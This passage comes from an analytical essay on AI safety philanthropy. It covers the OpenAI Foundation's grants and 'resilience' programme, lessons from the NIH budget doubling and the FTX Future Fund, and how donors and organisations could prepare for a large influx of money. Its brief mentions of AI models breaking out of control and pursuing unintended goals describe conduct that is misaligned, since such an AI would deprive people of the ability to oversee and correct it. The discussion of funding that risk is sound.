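| 10 September 2026 | Foundation, farm forecasting | $60 million | None stated | Not stated |
| 15 September 2026 | Foundation, health datasets | Over $125 million | None stated | Not stated |
| 1 October 2026 | Foundation, 163 community groups | $50 million | None stated | Not stated |
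| April to December 2026 | Foundation, total approved, overlapping the rows above | $1 billion | None stated | Several hundred million dollars |

The community grants come from the People-First AI Fund, which the Foundation launched in September 2025. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied to its first open call, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced the 163 recipients of the second fund, who may spend the money as they see fit and needn't use any particular AI product.

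The health grants are much larger. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* described more than $100 million in grants that the Foundation was finalising in April for six research institutions. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced grants for public datasets. One recipient, the University of North Carolina, will collect public data on hundreds of tumours to help researchers design cancer vaccines for individual patients. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the records of failed drug programmes.

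*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, describes the $250 million for workers as an initial commitment to grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own projects. The Foundation planned to announce the first initiatives later in 2026 and build a team to run some programmes directly, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. A funder that runs its own programmes doesn't need to find a founder for every missing project, but it still has to hire people who can do the work.

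The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) lists six recipients of the farm money, including the University of Chicago and Digital Green, which runs an advice app for farmers. Toler's *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services* confirms one of the six grants.

OpenAI's own spending is separate from the Foundation's. In September, the company committed $1 billion to help defend essential services against cyberattacks, starting in the US, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). At least part of that is AI tools and technical help, which may cost OpenAI much less than their stated value. Adding the commitment to the Foundation's grants would make the Foundation look twice as active as it was.

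The Foundation's announcements from spring 2026 onwards add up to about $725 million, or $475 million without the budget for workers. The approved total of $1 billion must therefore include at least $275 million, and perhaps $525 million, that these announcements don't describe, unless some amounts announced as "more than" a figure were well above it.

### Who runs the programmes

In March 2026, Taylor named people to run the Foundation's main programmes. Jacob Trefethen came from Coefficient Giving to lead life sciences. He had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants there. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over AI resilience. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, was due to start leading work with charities and other philanthropists in April. Her team runs the farm programme.

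The Foundation also hired a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold. It was still looking for an executive director to oversee its grantmaking when it began making nine-figure commitments.

Trefethen's programme announced its first $100 million within weeks, which fits Coefficient Giving's claim that a good grantmaker can move a lot of money in the first year. But he already knew the field, and medical research has many universities ready to receive large grants. His move from Coefficient Giving also didn't increase the number of experienced grantmakers in philanthropy as a whole. AI safety grantmaking probably lost little, because he had worked on science and health.

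The Foundation has also relied on outsiders. A commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta advised it to consult communities about AI and to give its nonprofit work much more money. For the farm programme, it chose groups that already work with governments and farmers, and these groups will adapt and deliver the forecasts.

OpenAI delegated more when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute selects the projects and Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's money could pay for about six to 120 of them. Delegating the selection is a quick way to fund AI safety work, provided that the institute has enough good applications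 and enough people to assess them.

### What "AI resilience" means

Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, compares AI with fire and electricity. Cities reduced the damage from fire with hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity became safer through insulated wires, circuit breakers, and independent testing bodies. He wants similar layers of protection around AI, and he sets out four areas for the Foundation's first grants:

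- Biological defences, such as detecting outbreaks, cleaning indoor air and making it harder to obtain dangerous materials.
- Cyberdefence, especially for important institutions that can't afford to protect themselves as well as large companies can.
- AI model safety, including independent testing and research on keeping models under human control.
- Research on how AI affects young people, which could guide schools, families and the makers of AI products.

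The programme had grown since March, when Taylor's initial list didn't include cyberdefence. Zaremba also counts AI's economic effects as part of resilience, although the Foundation runs its work on them separately.

This is a change from OpenAI's early thinking. Zaremba writes that the original team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He still considers alignment critical but now thinks it is only part of the job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "resilience-style approach" critical when he announced Zaremba's move, according to Business Today's *OpenAI names leaders for its nonprofit arm, pledges $1 billion*. Altman argued that no company could deal with the new threats alone.

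Good arguments support this breadth. Clean indoor air reduces the spread of an engineered virus whether its maker used ChatGPT, a stolen model or no AI at all. AI companies already spend heavily on the safety of their own models, whereas a small public body may have nobody to defend its computers against AI-assisted attacks. A donor who doubts that alignment research will succeed in time has a reason to fund both kinds of defence.

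The comparison with fire and electricity is less reassuring for the most severe risks. Cities learned from fires because people survived them and could rebuild. Zaremba himself warns that models could break out and pursue goals their makers didn't intend. If such a system were far more capable than people, there might be no second chance to add safeguards. He also points out that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to do the same for electricity, but may have only years for AI. People mainly worried about losing control of AI would want the model safety part to grow quickly.

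Critics have tended to focus more on OpenAI than on the definition of resilience. Observer mentions worries about energy use, jobs and mental health as the company races to dominate the industry. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people focus on whether the wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that it matters just as much whether OpenAI's product serves humanity. The Foundation controls the company, so its decisions about OpenAI's models could easily matter more than its grants.

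That control also complicates the plan to support independent evaluators. Taylor chairs both the company and the Foundation, and the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. METR, which refuses money from AI companies, would probably also turn down a grant from the Foundation.

### How much has gone to AI safety work?

Zaremba wrote around June 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants and would make them public soon. The Foundation had not published a list by 1 November, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what share is for AI safety work.

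If the $130 million in resilience money were split equally among the four areas, model safety would receive about $33 million, or 7% of the $475 million in announced grants. An equal split is only a guess. The true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 27%, which would require all of the resilience money to go to AI safety work. Some of the cyberdefence and biological work might also count as AI safety, such as research on stopping AI models from helping people make pathogens. Air filters and most research on children's use of chatbots would not.

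Applying the same 7% to everything the Foundation has approved gives just under $70 million. Manifund's guess of $250 million for 2026 would then be more than three times too high for AI safety work. It would be quite close for the whole resilience programme, which would total about $270 million on the same assumptions. Replacing Manifund's figure with $70 million would lower the field's expected income for the year from $1.85 billion to about $1.67 billion.

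Known AI safety grants made up 26% of the total in 2024, or about $2 million. In 2025 the share was close to zero because the community groups received almost all the money. A 7% share would be much smaller than the 2024 share, though the amount would be much larger, at perhaps $70 million.

### What the grants reveal about absorption

In eight months, the OpenAI Foundation approved about as much money as Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025, which is fairly good evidence that a new funder can approve money quickly. By Luke Muehlhauser's figures, granting $1 billion would require 10 to 33 grantmakers. A count of the Foundation's grant staff would show whether it hired that many or mostly relied on larger grants.

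Larger grants let the foundation commit more money to far fewer recipients. The six Alzheimer's institutions will receive an average of about $17 million, while the 163 community groups received an average of about $307,000. At the community groups' average, approving $1 billion would take more than 3,200 grants.

The Alzheimer's grants don't test whether AI safety organisations can grow, because they went to large research institutions that already have scientists, laboratories and finance departments. These institutions can often start a project by adding staff to an existing group or moving people from other work.

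The University of North Carolina's new cancer data initiative is a somewhat better comparison. It will show how quickly an established institution can start work in a new area, as RAND or a university would if it opened an AI safety team. But the university can draw on many trained biologists, while an AI safety team would have to recruit from a field of perhaps 1,400 people.

The community groups are closer in size to many AI safety nonprofits. The Foundation opened applications for the second fund on 15 June and announced the recipients on 1 October. This took three and a half months, about half as long as a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, and AI safety funders could copy the process for small grants. The fund provides little evidence about growth, because a few hundred thousand dollars may pay for two or three more staff, whereas the new donors will want some organisations to hire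 dozens.

The farm programme involves rapid growth. The recipients aim to help governments reach 100 million farmers within three years, and Digital Green's app now has about 2.1 million users. Success would still be weak evidence about AI safety work, because sending a forecast to another phone costs very little, while adding a research team requires people who are hard to find.

Only the resilience grants could directly test how much money the field can absorb. The missing list of recipients may mean that the Foundation had trouble finding good projects, or that contracts and announcements take time. To judge the field's capacity, outsiders would need not only a complete list but also each recipient's previous budget, whom it hired and what it produced a year or two later.

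The test could also be small. If model safety received $33 million of the $130 million, that would roughly match what Coefficient Giving's staff recommended for one year of funding to Redwood Research alone.

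## What happened when other funders or fields grew suddenly?

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are too recent for anyone to know how they affected organisations and careers, but the effects of some older funding surges have had time to appear. One of these surges went to a field far larger than AI safety, and the others came from newly rich donors in a similar position to Anthropic's founders and staff.

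### The NIH budget, 1998 to 2003

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main funder of basic biological research in the US. In 1998 a bipartisan group in Congress wanted to double its budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or roughly 14% a year. AI safety giving grew much faster than that in 2026.

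In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the economists Freeman and Van Reenen studied how the money affected scientists. They did not measure pay directly, but cited a 1998 argument that when the number of scientists can't grow quickly, extra funding goes into higher wages at first and produces little extra research.

Their budget figures suggest this effect was modest. Spending grew by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66% after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research. Research costs therefore rose about 16% over the five years, compared with about 10% for consumer prices. Labs could hire from abroad, which probably limited the rise in costs. Much of the growth in postdocs, who have a doctorate and work in a senior scientist's lab on temporary contracts, came from people born outside the US, about half of whom had also trained abroad.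 AI safety has no comparable reserve of trained people and competes for staff with some of the world's richest companies, so its pay could rise more.

The NIH spent much of the money on larger grants. Its standard grant to a scientist and their team is called an R01. The average R01 for a new project grew from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, a rise of 59%, while the number of these grants rose by 30%. Larger grants accounted for nearly two thirds of the growth in spending on new projects. Coefficient Giving has recently grown in much the same way.

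| R01 and similar grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants: applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| First-time applicants: grants | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| First-time applicants: success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Experienced applicants: applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Experienced applicants: grants | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Experienced applicants: success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

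Applicants' chances didn't improve even while the budget was doubling, because more money attracted more applications. Experienced scientists gained most, winning 20% more grants in 2003 than in 1998, while first-time applicants won 11% more. According to a passage quoted in The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012), the share of investigators with more than one R01 rose from 22% to 29%. Older researchers had better preliminary data and more practice at writing applications.

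Young scientists got more temporary jobs but few permanent ones. While the NIH budget doubled, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18% and the number of senior life science faculty by 13%. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20–30% of the larger number in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. Postdocs' prospects began to decline well before 1998, so the doubling didn't cause the decline, but the NIH didn't use the new money to reverse it either.

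### When the growth stopped

NIH spending grew by 3% in 2004 and had stopped growing by 2006. Adjusted for research costs, it was 10.9% lower in 2007 than in 2004. The number of grants fell, but applications kept rising because the people who had entered the field during the boom were still there and needed money.

Scientists responded to worse odds by writing more proposals. A successful new project took an average of 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The share of successful applicants who were funded on their first submission fell from 51% to 28%, and rewriting a proposal could delay a project by about a year. Scientists also had less time to review other people's proposals.

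In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, the same economists report that labs came under pressure to cut staff and that the NIH reduced the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%. They found that much of the harm fell on people who had trained during the boom and were looking for jobs after it.

A field can do this to its newcomers without any cut in funding. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the size of a research workforce with a simple equation:

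K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Suppose AI safety has 1,400 researchers, 10% leave each year, and new donors pay for the field to double in each of the next two years. It would need 1,540 newcomers in the first year and 3,080 in the second, when it would reach 5,600 people. If it then stayed at that size, it would need only 560 newcomers a year. Training programmes that had expanded to supply 3,080 people would have to shrink by more than four fifths, even though donors were still paying for every existing job.

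The economists recommend gradual growth, partly for this reason and partly because they expect disruption to rise faster than the size of the change. If disruption rises with the square of the change, opening five labs in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five in total. They treat research done in the fifth year as about as useful as research done in the first, which is reasonable for most of biology. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years has to weigh the disruption against the harm from delay, and could sensibly choose a faster and more wasteful expansion.

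It is hard to tell how much extra science the NIH money bought. Biomedical publications from US labs kept growing steadily after 1999, with no obvious acceleration, but a count of papers ignores their quality, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the money. Most scientists thought the doubling had sped up discovery, but the economist Adam Jaffe, who supports more research funding, argued in *Double research funding?* that the increase had hurt scientists.

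The NIH had enough projects and reviewers when its budget began to grow. In 1998 it received more than 20,000 applications for these grants, and it had standing panels of experts to rank them. The field lacked permanent posts and, later, lasting funding. AI safety has perhaps 45 grantmakers and a workforce smaller than the number of first-time applicants who won NIH grants in 1998, so it would probably run into trouble sooner.

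Donors can keep funding steadier than Congress, which sets the NIH budget each year. A foundation with $100 billion can choose a payout rate that it expects to sustain, and can keep a reserve for bad years. Freeman and Van Reenen similarly suggested that universities save a small part of each grant to support researchers when budgets levelled off. A fall in Anthropic's share price could still cause funding to stop suddenly if donors had made commitments on the assumption that the price would keep rising.

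### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave money away quickly, which most new philanthropies struggle to do, but then its money disappeared. It opened in February 2022 with wealth from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

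The fund had a handful of staff. It relied partly on regrantors, more than 100 outsiders who could recommend grants from their own budgets, and about a quarter of the money went through them. Regranting lets a funder use many people's knowledge without hiring them.

It also offers a partial way around a problem that Rob Reich raised in his discussion with Alexander Berger for Asterisk. Reich has found that rich donors in Silicon Valley want to give highly effectively, finish within their lifetimes, and avoid having a large staff. He thinks they can usually have only two of these. The Future Fund gave money quickly with few staff, but it closed before anyone could learn much about how effective its regrantors' choices were.

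FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned. Some nonprofits had planned around grants that never arrived. Others had received their grants but then faced demands to return the money because it came from a fraud. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman thinks nonprofits would not face such demands over donations from Anthropic's employees, even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately.

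People who had changed careers had less protection than organisations with reserves. One member of the effective altruism movement tentatively recalls that the Future Fund roughly doubled the money available for AI safety, and that some people who had been donating from well-paid jobs left them to start new organisations. When the fund closed, the money fell back to about its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so the funding bar was much higher than before. Hundreds of people may have made such a move and regretted it, though that is a guess and nobody seems to have counted.

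In the few months it operated, the Future Fund met its lower target but was still far from its higher one, so it never tested whether the field could use $1 billion in a year. It did not stop because of a shortage of staff or projects.

The difference between FTX and Anthropic matters most for money that charities have already received, because a charity can sell donated shares and keep the cash whatever happens to the company later. A pledge is much less secure. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so its shares are very unlikely to lose all their value within days, as the Future Fund's money did. But someone who leaves a job because a donor has promised three years of funding still takes a risk, although a smaller one than with FTX.

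### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about $665 million in Shiba Inu, another cryptocurrency. FLI had to sell the coins before it could spend the money. That July it announced a grant programme of $25 million over several years, less than 4% of the gift.

FLI was still granting slowly four years later. Manifund puts its 2025 grants at about $7 million, or roughly 1% of what Buterin gave. If that year was typical, FLI granted around $28 million between 2022 and 2025 and would take about 95 years to grant the full amount. FLI has used more than it has granted, because it also spends money on its own advocacy.

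It seems more likely that FLI granted so little because it preferred to run its own campaigns and keep a large reserve than because it found few projects it wanted to support. Doubt about future income can't explain the low figure, since FLI had already received an enormous sum, and it could have afforded to hire grantmakers. The amount it granted is therefore weak evidence of how much the field could have absorbed.

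Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could end up in a similar position to FLI, since it has no timetable for spending either. It will be able to sell its holdings more easily, because Anthropic's shares trade in large volumes. FLI's experience is less relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, which has already approved more in eight months than Buterin gave.

### The Navigation Fund

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb financed The Navigation Fund, which has grown more steadily. It received $1.309 billion in 2023 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and granted about $4 million that year, according to *The Navigation Fund*, Cause IQ's summary of its tax filing. It granted $35.1 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. By 2025 it was granting over $60 million a year, according to the fund's own *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*.

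The Navigation Fund's fifteenfold increase in grants over two years is measured from a misleading starting point. *The Navigation Fund*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, dates the foundation's start to November 2023, so it may have had only a few weeks to make its first $4 million of grants. From 2024 to 2025 its grants grew by a factor of about 1.7, close to the ordinary growth rate of AI safety giving.

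At first the fund had three employees and gave most of its money to intermediaries. It made one grant of $2.375 million to Food System Innovations, which equals the total its filing lists for farm animal welfare ($2 million) and climate ($375,000). Those two programmes reached 22 nonprofits, so the fund appears to have supported all of them through Food System Innovations. It also sent $1.75 million for criminal justice reform to Vanguard Charitable, which hosts donor-advised funds.

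The 2024 filing names a president, an executive vice president, a grants and operations director, and programme officers for criminal justice, farm animals and open science. The fund made nine grants that year, averaging $3.9 million. If the three programme officers handled all of them, each would have handled an average of nearly $12 million, a little above the average that Coefficient Giving advertised to applicants. Grants above $10 million make up the largest share of the fund's giving, according to Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. Few charities in these fields could use that much themselves, so most of the largest grants probably still went to organisations that pass money on.

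Staff seem to have been the main limit in the first year, because the fund already had money and established charities to support. For example, it agreed to replace Open Philanthropy's funding for the Shrimp Welfare Project until the end of 2026. Open Philanthropy had been providing 80–90% of that charity's money. A new funder can grow quickly by taking over grants like this one, which makes the charity more secure but doesn't necessarily expand its work.

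Hiring may matter less from now on. The $60 million is about 4.7% of the fund's assets at the end of 2024, close to the legal minimum payout for US private foundations. The fund could stay at this level indefinitely without running short of staff or projects. Like FLI, it would then be limited mainly by its own decision about how long the money should last.

The Navigation Fund is also an easy test because it is small. Anthropic's founders could each set up a fund of its size without making much difference to their fortunes, and it would take 83 such funds to grant $5 billion a year.

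AI safety may not have received much from this fund. When the fund started, it listed safe AI among its causes and advertised for a programme officer to lead that work. Its 2024 filing lists no such officer, and its website later gave climate change, farm animal welfare and criminal justice as its key areas.

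## What needs to be built first, and what if the money does not come?

The Navigation Fund could start with three employees because intermediaries were ready to take most of its money. AI safety has fewer such intermediaries and little time to create more. Anthropic's founders will be free to give away all their pledged shares by mid-November 2027, so anything that takes over a year to build will be too late for the first large gifts.

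| Preparation | Rough time needed | Latest start to be ready by November 2027 | If the money doesn't come |
|---|---|---|---|
| New organisations | 2–3 years | November 2024 to November 2025 | Many will need other donors or close |
| Managers and operations staff | 12–18 months | May to November 2026 | Still useful, but their salaries continue |
| Grantmakers | 12–18 months | May to November 2026 | Existing funders can employ them |
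| Agreements to buy computing power | 3–12 months | November 2026 to August 2027 | A fixed contract could waste a lot of money |
| Donor advice | 1–6 months | May to October 2027 | Little lost |

These times are estimates. The estimate for grantmakers relies on Luke Muehlhauser's experience that junior recruits moved a great deal of money within 18 months. An organisation founded in January 2027 may not be ready for a $10 million grant until 2029, but it would still be useful then because most donors will probably spread their giving over several years.

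### New organisations and their managers

A new project can avoid some early paperwork by finding a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants on its behalf and usually handles its accounts. This can save a founder months of work, but it doesn't remove the need to find founders. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety projects, lists Ashgro, which specialises in such projects, and SparkWell, which hosts nonprofit projects until they can become independent.

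Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, tries to produce founders through its Astra Fellowship. Fellows who start an organisation get money and help with hiring, fundraising and business operations, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. Earlier fellows co-founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Constellation has a separate incubator for people who already have a strong proposal.

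Organisations mostly have to prepare their own managers and operations staff. An adviser who helps global health charities expand thinks organisations linked to effective altruism often make the mistakes of expecting founders to manage everyone while also raising money and setting strategy, and of saving money by going without a finance chief or personnel department. Once a charity has 100 staff, its founders no longer know everyone, so they also need a reliable way to find out what is happening on the front line.

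Funders could fix much of this cheaply. A finance chief, a personnel manager and an operations generalist at $250,000 each would cost an organisation $750,000 a year. Doing this at 20 organisations would cost $15 million a year, less than 1% of what AI safety nonprofits expect to receive in 2026. The hires would let these organisations expand more quickly if large gifts arrived, and would probably help them run better even without the gifts.

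### Training grantmakers

Astra's strategy and governance stream was due to run from September 2026 to February 2027, with more than 25 mentors from Coefficient Giving and other organisations. Fellows receive $8,400 a month, and *Astra Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, also mentions a research budget of about $15,000 a month. Over five months, the two come to about $117,000 per fellow. Most fellows do research with a mentor, so the stream will train far fewer grantmakers than it has places.

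The MATS stream run with Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team is closer to an apprenticeship. Fellows help lead grant investigations, assess incoming proposals and draft parts of future calls for proposals. They also interview experts about missing projects and encourage people to take them on, which gives them some practice in active grantmaking.

These two programmes share some mentors. Constellation lists six Coefficient Giving staff as Astra mentors, and two of them, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, also mentor in the MATS stream. Supervising fellows takes time they could otherwise spend on grants. If each of the six trained one new grantmaker who made $30 million in grants a year, the field could grant another $180 million a year. But an extra $5 billion would need 50 or more new grantmakers.

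A newer project, grantmaking.ai, lets people practise without an experienced supervisor. It is a public database of AI safety projects seeking money, where reviewers and anyone else can comment. Its first round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Three reviewers recommended grants, and the organisers set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to give away. Someone with good judgement but no connections could build a public record this way. But commenters might copy one another. The organisers considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but didn't in the first round.

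By early August 2026, grantmaking.ai's first round had paid 18 grants worth $557,800 and offered eight more worth $239,650, according to Manifund, which handles the money. They included $50,000 for a researcher working on verifying AI training and $27,000 for a group in Argentina. The organisers hoped to continue at about $1 million a month. At the first round's average of about $31,000 a grant, that would mean nearly 400 grants a year, totalling $12 million. This would be useful for beginners and small projects, but it is only about 0.2% of $5 billion.

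Manifund's regranting programme had spent $5.2 million by 2026. *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that one early grant, to the research group Timaeus, would be worth more than the programme's whole budget. This judges the programme in hindsight, by its best result, but regranting does let a funder see how someone chooses grants before trusting them with more money.

### Advising donors

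Donor advice can be ready soonest, because several organisations, including Longview and Coefficient Giving, already offer it. Longview has a service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, which offers its grantmakers' top recommendations and access to a private Frontier AI Fund. Longview had only six AI grantmakers in November 2025, so if a few hundred new clients joined, it would need many more advisers or the clients would mostly have to use the fund.

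Cari Tuna had much less help when she began giving. She told the Associated Press that people often advised her to follow her passions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*, and she found few others who asked how to do the most good with a gift. She and Dustin Moskovitz eventually started their own research organisation. An Anthropic engineer can use what that organisation learned, but may also want a second opinion from someone who disagrees with it.

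Counterfactual Capital is meant to provide one, focused on neglected areas of AI safety. Its co-founder Sophie Kim, a Stanford student on a gap year, said in spring 2026 that it was still in its early stages, so the field can't rely on it for the first wave of gifts.

### Reserving computing power

Agreements to buy computing power seem to have progressed least. Public efforts are mainly budgets for individual researchers and Nvidia's commitment to the UK. An Astra fellow who spent the whole $15,000 monthly budget could rent seven or eight H100 chips nonstop at the October transaction price.

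Donors who expect to need far more computing could buy an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to rent chips later at an agreed price. If a cloud company charged 5% for an option on $200 million of computing, donors would pay $10 million and lose only that if their money or research plans fell through. Under a binding order, they could owe the full $200 million. They would need a separate agreement for access to the leading AI models.

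### Should donors give before the influx?

Jeff Kaufman argues for giving earlier, based on his experience of running a programme that took time to expand. Money that arrives before the influx can help an organisation prepare to use later gifts, and it competes with much less other money than it would afterwards. He usually gives away 50%, and in December 2025 he was considering giving some of his savings as well. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, began to fund it.

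In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. The second $100,000 therefore adds either 9% to this year's funding or 1% to next year's.

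Kaufman told a commenter that his argument rested less on falling returns than on the value of smooth funding, since a charity can usually do more with steadier growth. Suppose, for simplicity, that a given percentage increase in yearly funding always does the same amount of good. The $100,000 he held back would then have to add 9% to next year's budget too, to do as much good as it would have this year.

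| Other donors' gifts next year | What the $100,000 must grow to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $909,000 |
| $4 million | $364,000 |
| $2 million | $182,000 |
| $1 million | $91,000 |

If the influx is as large as Kaufman describes, a donor who waits a year would have to make nine times his money to do better than by giving now. If next year's gifts are no larger than this year's, waiting is better even if he loses a little, because two equal years should get similar amounts of money.

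Kaufman can't know which of these years he will get. If the only possibilities are the first row and the last, and he earns nothing on his savings, he should hold the money back only if he thinks the influx is at least 90% likely not to arrive. If his savings double in a year, the threshold drops to about 41%. Neither figure includes the benefit of having organisations ready when the money comes, which favours giving early, or the harm of laying off staff if it doesn't.

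Events have since strengthened part of his case. When he wrote, a prediction market's median date for Anthropic's listing was June 2027, and the company's expected value was about $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at about five times the expected value.

But early money is less scarce than it was. A commenter had pointed out that large funders should move money from later years to earlier ones until a dollar did equal good in both, and Coefficient Giving has partly done so. If the field's income rises from $1.6 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion, a small donor's savings would have to grow about fourfold to make up for waiting. That is still far more than most investments return in a year or two. For work that the new donors are unlikely to support, such as campaigning for a pause, funding may not jump at all, so Kaufman's argument for hurrying doesn't apply.

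The case Will MacAskill makes for holding money back until the intelligence explosion is strongest if investments grow very fast and later spending does at least as much good. If investments double every year, as in the informal $7 billion estimate, a dollar becomes eight in three years.

The donor also has to be able to spend the money usefully at the end. By then, AI may have escaped human control, or companies and governments may have already made the decisions that a grant could have influenced. If the chance of losing the opportunity is 20% a year, there is a 51% chance that it will still exist after three years. The eight dollars are then worth $4.10 on average. At an ordinary return of 10% a year, the original dollar would be worth 68 cents after the same discount.

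As Carol N argued, exceptional returns would also enrich later donors, so the field may have plenty of money in the case where waiting was most profitable. For a small donor without unusual access to investments, giving early to organisations that are building capacity seems the better choice. A donor with billions has more reason to hold some back, because the field can't use it all at once.

### Ways the money could fail to arrive

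*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. That price could fall as quickly as it has risen. On 3 December, according to CNA, the shares were on course to add about $140 billion to the company's value in one day, more than the founders' whole pledge was worth at the listing.

Anthropic has also made roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to MarketBeat. Those bills would be hard to pay if growth slowed. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times warned that slower construction of data centres could hold back the company's development, and therefore its revenue and valuation. Cheaper models that anyone can download could also force Anthropic to cut prices. The drop in the first week is little evidence of any of these problems, since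 Facebook fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012.

The founders can revoke their pledges, but delaying their gifts could do almost as much damage to an organisation's plans. Wealth managers may encourage employees to delay theirs too. *Charitable giving after Buffett* (Almazora, 2026) reports that wealth planners want the newly rich to work out how much cash they can get before thinking about their legacy. This is sensible advice, and it could easily take a year to follow. Some nonprofits seem to understand the risk. KSL reported at the listing that they were not counting on an immediate windfall.

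Donors may also give promptly, but to other causes. An AI safety organisation can use a cash reserve to get through a delay, but if its expected donors have decided to fund malaria nets instead, the reserve only gives it time to find other donors or shrink gradually.

### Twenty hires and a missing gift

Suppose an organisation hires 20 people on 1 July 2027 at $250,000 a year each, or $5 million a year in total. It has enough money to pay them for one year, and a new donor has promised to give another $5 million on 1 July 2028. The organisation gives staff three months' notice before dismissing them.

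| | No reserve | 12-month reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Cash needed before hiring | $5 million | $10 million |
| Last date to give notice | 1 April 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
| Gift arrives on time | Everyone stays | Everyone stays, and the reserve is intact |
| Gift arrives six months late | The money runs out first | Everyone stays, with $2.5 million of the reserve left |
| Gift never arrives | 20 people lose their jobs after a year | 20 people lose their jobs after two years, unless another donor steps in |

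Without a reserve, the director has to decide three months before the gift is due whether to dismiss people. The reserve gives her another year, but it means giving up a year of growth, because the same $10 million could have paid 40 people instead of 20. That is a serious drawback for donors who expect transformative AI very soon.

Staged hiring costs less. The organisation could start with five managers and operations staff, who cost $1.25 million a year, and keep another $1.25 million in reserve. It could select the other 15 people now and have them start when the gift arrives. If the gift never arrives, the organisation has only five salaries to cover, which an existing funder might be willing to take on. If it does arrive, and the 15 start six months later than they otherwise would have, the field loses seven and a half person-years of work. The delay matters less if the organisation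 couldn't have supervised 15 newcomers in July.

A multi-year grant gives the same security as a reserve without leaving cash in the organisation's account. A funder could commit $15 million for three years and pay $5 million each July. Redwood Research and Epoch AI already have this kind of support. The funder could make the third payment depend on a review in the second year.

Existing funders could also guarantee a new donor's gifts, paying only if the donor fails to. Suppose Coefficient Giving guaranteed gifts of $5 million to each of 20 organisations. If each gift had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, Coefficient Giving would expect to pay for six of them, or $30 million. But a crash in Anthropic's shares could make all 20 fail at once, and Coefficient Giving would then owe $100 million.

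The funders most likely to offer such guarantees could also be poorer at that moment, since Moskovitz, Tuna and Jaan Tallinn were all early investors in Anthropic. A guarantee protects organisations well against slow or forgetful donors, but it would protect them against a crash only if the guarantor had already sold some AI shares and kept the proceeds in something safer. New donors could do the same with enough shares to cover two or three years of promised grants, as soon as the lock-up allows.

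People considering a job at one of these organisations face a similar risk, as those who changed careers before FTX collapsed found out. An employer can at least tell candidates how many months of their salary it already has in the bank and how many depend on money that has been promised but not received.

### Hundreds of charities and the same few donors

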